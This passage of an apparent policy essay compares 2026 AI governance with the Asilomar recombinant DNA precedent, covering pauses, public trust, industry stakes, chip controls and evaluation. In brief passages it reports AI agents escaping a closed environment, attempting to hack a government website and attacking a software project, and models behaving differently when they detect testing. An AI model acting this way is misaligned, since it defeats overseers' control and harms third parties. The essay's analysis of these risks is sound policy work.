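Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, opposes slowing the research. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time. But she argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a firm that sells encryption products,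 though her argument does not depend on it.

Her case shows where the parallel with 1974 is weakest. If a biologist did not splice a toxin gene into a bacterium, that bacterium did not exist, but the weaknesses in encryption already existed, as Anthropic and OpenAI stress, and somebody else may find them. A pause therefore helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. The NSA could answer that research does create something new, a working method that a spy could steal. It is uncertain how much time a pause could gain. According to one of the Reuters sources, Chinese models were only an estimated 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's halt had already lasted nearly two months.

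On the evidence so far, this was not scientist-led governance, because although researchers raised the alarm, the NSA, an intelligence agency, asked for the pause and may decide who can take part in future. Security clearances could exclude many of the foreign experts at American laboratories, and one source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Unlike the Berg letter, the NSA's request was not public, so researchers in China could not have joined the pause.

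### Whether Asilomar is the wrong model

Some critics think AI researchers should never have borrowed from Asilomar. Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the 2017 conference let a small group set the agenda around distant risks from superintelligence, kept the public out and strengthened industry's control over the rules. They find the principles narrow even on familiar subjects. The principle on personal data, for instance, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

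They also recall that many of Asilomar's organisers had doubts. At a workshop in 2000, twenty-five years after the conference, participants concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, assurances about containment had not settled the dispute over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. All three objections apply at least as strongly to AI.

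The criticism that these attempts serve industry fits some better than others. The institute that produced the 2017 principles also issued the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, which both asked companies to stop developing their most valuable products. The criticism that insiders turn AI into a technical question fits OpenAI's pause more closely. The company asked whether its models could get out of a closed environment and how quickly staff could stop them. Those questions matter, but answering them would not settle whether anyone should build such models or who should profit from them.

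Defenders of expert leadership can reply that outsiders could not have seen some of these hazards in time. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that nobody else could use, and OpenAI's own monitors caught the agent that reached the chatbot. This is a good reason to require insiders to look for hazards and report them, but a weaker reason to trust them to notice everything. Condon reports that Transluce, an independent AI evaluation group, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

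Seeing a hazard first also does not give anyone the right to decide what to do about it. The Cambridge review board reached a workable decision although none of its members had done biological research. A similar board could not yet judge the cryptographic findings because the companies are withholding the methods. They have good reason to for now, but that reason should weaken as organisations replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

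## Does AI meet the conditions for transfer

By December 2026, AI met few of the conditions that had helped biologists keep control of recombinant DNA. The table rates the United States, the European Union and China on the three original conditions and on the absence of a security stake, which the Soviet case showed mattered. As before, "yes" means the condition holds.

| | United States | European Union | China |
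|---|---|---|---|
| Public trust | No | Partly | Probably |
| Low industry stake | No | Partly | No |
| Weak mass politics | No | No | Yes |
| No security stake | No | Partly | No |

The American scores rest on good evidence. The Chinese score for trust is closer to a guess.

### Public trust

Americans are uneasy about AI and doubt that their politicians can handle it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked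 confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

These questions were not about scientists. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may agree with Geoffrey Hinton. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has more relevant figures, comparing American adults with people who had published or presented at AI conferences. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The biologists of 1974 warned people about a danger that few had heard of. A committee of typical AI experts would have the harder task of reassuring people who are already more worried than its members.

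*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China that included questions about trust in research institutes. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with research institutes, technology firms and the European Union in between. Americans may therefore distrust all of these institutions, but their own government slightly less than the others. Chinese people would probably accept a safety rule more readily from their own government than from an international group of scientists, and much more readily than from the US government.

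In a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which the AI Index reproduces, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The share was 42% in France, 49% in Germany and 81% in Singapore. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, so the wording matters a good deal.

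The Ipsos results on trust do not include China. Chinese respondents were among the most excited about AI, and fewer than half said it made them nervous. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, likewise found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. But people can be excited about a product without trusting whoever writes its safety rules. Survey respondents in a one-party state also have reason to be careful about what they say.

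Europeans' answers to the 1977 poll on science were too uniform for trust to explain why their countries diverged. The AI figures vary more, but they don't support the claim that public trust in scientists keeps legislatures from intervening. Trust in the government as a regulator is lowest in the United States, which has no general federal statute on AI, and higher in France and Germany, which are subject to a European one. This is only a rough test, because these figures measure trust in government rather than in scientists.

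Experts also distrust the developers. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also object that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

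The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company. Few of the prominent signatories work for a leading developer. People with such different aims would be unlikely to agree on rules to replace Anthropic's.

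At Asilomar, only four or five people voted against the statement, and the rest could plausibly speak for their field. AI scientists in 2026 have no such consensus, so a foreign government that wanted to copy their position would first have to decide which scientists to listen to.

### Industry stakes

Paul Berg attributed part of Asilomar's success to where scientists worked. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, summarised in Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, he wrote that most scientists working with recombinant DNA in the 1970s had jobs in public institutions, so they could get together and voice their opinions. He added that economic self-interest now affected many issues in science and technology. Berg's memory was a little selective, since two signatories of his own letter applied for a patent in 1974. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial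 Fate* also finds disputes over commercialisation from the start. But universities still paid the two signatories' salaries, and their laboratories could survive without the patent.

AI researchers mostly work outside universities. According to Stanford's 2023 AI Index, about 65% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2021 and 28% into universities. Ten years earlier, the shares were roughly equal. Academics can still study a model after its release, but few could train a leading one.

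The sums of money are also much larger than in 1981, when Hoechst embarrassed the West German government by promising $70 million over ten years to a laboratory in Boston. Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates in *AI wasn't overhyped* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company had also signed deals obliging it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months.

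These commitments make restraint expensive. At $70 billion a year, Anthropic would spend about $190 million a day, or roughly $2 billion during a pause as long as OpenAI's eleven days. It wouldn't waste all of that, because it could use the chips to serve customers. But it makes no profit under standard accounting rules, and its new shareholders expect it to grow.

The stake is smaller in Europe. Investors valued Mistral, the best-known European developer, at €11.7 billion in September 2025, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's value in November 2026. But many European companies use AI and want lighter rules for it. China's developers include Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest companies.

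Scientist-led governance continued in the United States and Switzerland in the 1970s despite industry's large stake, and American companies even helped scientists defeat the bills in Congress. AI companies could help defeat a statute too. But when the bills failed in the 1970s, control stayed outside the companies, with an NIH committee made up mainly of academics. If an AI bill fails, most decisions stay with the companies' own managers, who have far more money at stake than any biologist at Asilomar did.

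### Elections, jobs and power bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also says that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that groups campaigning for AI safety did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

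AI's critics can point to their own jobs and bills, whereas the biologists' critics worried about a hazard in a few laboratories. Seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Electricity costs may matter even more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs and 21% chose job losses.

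Data centres also give critics a local project to oppose, as Harvard's planned laboratory did in Cambridge, Massachusetts. But a town that refuses a data centre has little power over AI, because the company can build elsewhere and train the same model there. Local opposition is therefore more likely to raise costs and frighten politicians than to halt research directly.

A successful lawsuit against an AI developer could also lead the AI industry to want a statute, as German industry did after a lawsuit stopped Hoechst's insulin plant in 1989. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that people have begun suing AI companies over loss of control.

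The European Union has active unions, parties and campaign groups, and its parliament has already legislated on AI. In China, no opposition party or independent union could force the government to act. The Communist Party leadership decides how much the risk matters, ministries and companies bargain over the rules, and selected scientists advise. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The leadership would not have needed a campaign to put these risks on its agenda.

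The earlier finding that weak mass politics kept legislatures out needs qualifying. Weak mass politics only removes public pressure on a government to legislate. The government can still want a law for its own reasons, as China's did after the He Jiankui case.

### Chips as a substitute for grants

The NIH could enforce its Guidelines because it paid for the research, but no public funder pays for the training of leading AI models. Governments might be able to enforce rules through chips instead. Training such a model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them, so a government that controls their sale can influence which organisations, including private firms, train which models.

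*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. In one proposal, "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own leading developers, share AI's benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that didn't join. Restricting chips in this way resembles the NIH's arrangement, in which biologists had to follow the rules to keep their funding.

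American chip controls already have some force. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them, but since 19 November 2026 a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule*. Unnamed sources told the Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

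But the United States is using the controls to slow a rival, whatever safety rules that rival follows, so Moonshot could not get its chips back by adopting a better safety framework. The controls could enforce common rules only if the United States promised access in exchange for compliance and China believed the promise. Hatz notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see an American-run system for chips the same way.

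### How many developers have to agree

AI looks favourable for self-government in one respect, because perhaps a dozen companies in the world can train models near the frontier. That is fewer than the number of laboratories using recombinant DNA in Australia in 1980, where scientists thought pressure from colleagues would be enough.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

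An agreement that left out the open-weight developers would therefore delay a dangerous ability by a few months at most. Including them would add only a few companies, several of them Chinese, but those companies would have to stop publishing their best models, which is how many of them attract users. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas biologists could hope that an escaped K-12 bacterium would die.

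### Estimates of the risk

Governments relaxed the recombinant DNA rules within about four years, partly because biologists learned that the weakened bacteria survived and spread poorly. That evidence stayed valid as the technique improved, but the most reassuring evidence about AI may not stay valid as models become more capable. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

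Experiments on AI are also harder to interpret than the polyoma experiment, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which the mice could not do. In a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. Their better behaviour might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

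Some of AI's risks may still turn out smaller than people fear, as those of recombinant DNA did. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September, AI company leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Leading biologists, by contrast, told Congress in 1977 that the danger was shrinking and a law was unnecessary.

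### The security stake

The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a matter of national security. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The European Union has a smaller security stake because defence remains largely a matter for its member states.

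The two presidents have talked about the danger. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

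An unwritten promise about military decisions would be almost impossible to check. The Soviet Union signed a public treaty against biological weapons and violated it for years. AI is less hidden than the Soviet programme was, because private companies do much of the work and sell the results. But the American request to pause cryptography research shows how quickly an intelligence agency can make part of the field secret, and outsiders know even less about what Chinese agencies ask of Chinese companies.

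### What governments have already done

Governments acted on AI before researchers had rules to offer, whereas scientists wrote the rules for recombinant DNA and governments then decided whether to accept them.

The European Union went furthest with its AI Act of 2024, a statute that binds companies in all member states and sets duties according to risk. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission reports that this ban began to apply in December. The amendment did not return any authority to researchers.

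The United States still has no general AI statute, but its government has gained a good deal of control over AI. A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" under which officials can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw models that month and asked OpenAI to limit a release. In early November, the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works, according to The Information. By contrast, the NIH published its Guidelines and opened its committee's meetings, so a biologist who disagreed with a decision could at least find out the rule behind it.

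This American arrangement fits none of the four outcomes well. No statute has replaced the developers' own rules, but the state can override them. The nearest precedent is Japan in the 1970s, where ministries controlled the work through guidelines that companies had little wish to defy.

Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). Faster legislation will not necessarily be strict, and the government also wants its AI industry to grow.

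### What is left for scientists

German biologists lost the argument over a statute in 1990 but kept two-thirds of the seats on the committee that assessed experiments. AI researchers could hope for a similar role, and the European Union has so far given them the largest one. In 2025 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Most of the large developers signed, though Meta refused. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of the companies. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, but the office decides what to do. The German committee was also advisory under the 1990 Act, but it regularly helped assess experiments.

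The independence rule avoids the trouble Britain had when members of GMAG advised companies whose proposals they were judging. It also excludes everyone who currently builds the most advanced models, and those people often know the most about them.

Evaluators can work without a formal seat, but they depend on access. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, and the examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. When a company grants access voluntarily, evaluators have a reason not to offend it, so a legal right to examine models would make their findings more credible.

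The details of such a law would matter. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could therefore have looked for a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator who found a serious but less immediate danger could have done little about it.

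Governments also employ evaluators directly, which makes the evaluators vulnerable to changes in policy. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December, the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. China Focus sees the renaming as part of a wider American shift from managing shared risks to competing over technology, though a new name need not change the tests.

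China Focus also reports that in February 2025 scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence set up a network for safety research. This appears to be the body that Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the China AI Safety and Development Association in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They consider it a pivotal development for China's governance of frontier AI but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. Its founders can advise the government and speak to foreign colleagues. Nothing suggests that they can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, and they have no parliament or free press to turn to if officials ignore them.

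### The case for shared technical rules

The conditions for transfer mainly explain who kept authority. In the 1970s, technical rules spread much more easily than authority did, even to countries as different as Hungary and Sweden. The United States, the European Union and China could therefore adopt similar AI safety rules even if AI meets none of the conditions in the table.

Governments copied the NIH Guidelines because they needed rules quickly and had no better evidence of their own. They are in much the same position with AI now. American officials need criteria for examining models before release, the European code will need revision as models improve, and China still has to write the standards it has promised. The leading developers also use similar methods and face many of the same hazards, so a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen should work equally well in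 China and the United States.

The people who could spread AI rules between countries already know each other. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI, China Focus reports. Similar meetings let EMBO's biologists spread the NIH Guidelines, though EMBO could not impose them.

Some rules would also reveal little to a rival. Hatz describes research on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. This suggests starting with simple measures, such as training models without live internet access, being able to stop a job within seconds, and telling other developers when a model escapes. A company could publish any of these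 measures without explaining how to build its models.

### The case against

The NIH Guidelines became easier to follow almost every year. Once biologists thought the danger was smaller, a country that had copied the rules could relax them too, and nobody gained much by abandoning them. AI rules would probably have to become stricter as models become more capable. Each change would raise companies' costs and give governments a new reason to suspect that their rivals were cheating, so even if every country adopted the same rules in 2027, they might not keep them for long.

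AI also lacks anything like the NIH's scale of physical containment, which let a biologist look up primate DNA and find that it required P4. Nobody can look up what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so developers have to test it afterwards, and the tests soon go out of date. Sharing detailed results with a foreign government would also reveal what the model can do, which security agencies want to keep secret. China and the United States could adopt identically worded rules and then apply them to models that neither would let the other examine.

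Shared safety measures might even speed up the race. Hatz discusses a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest between closely matched rivals, and the gap between American and Chinese models is now only a few months.

These objections are strong against any rule that would stop a company from building or releasing a valuable model. No government is likely to enforce such a rule on its developers while it suspects a rival of ignoring the rule. The objections are weaker against rules for running a training job safely, because a developer that prevents its own models from escaping benefits even if nobody else does the same. A Chinese company could cut its training runs off from the internet without trusting the United States, and OpenAI's account of its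 September escape gives it a good reason to do so.
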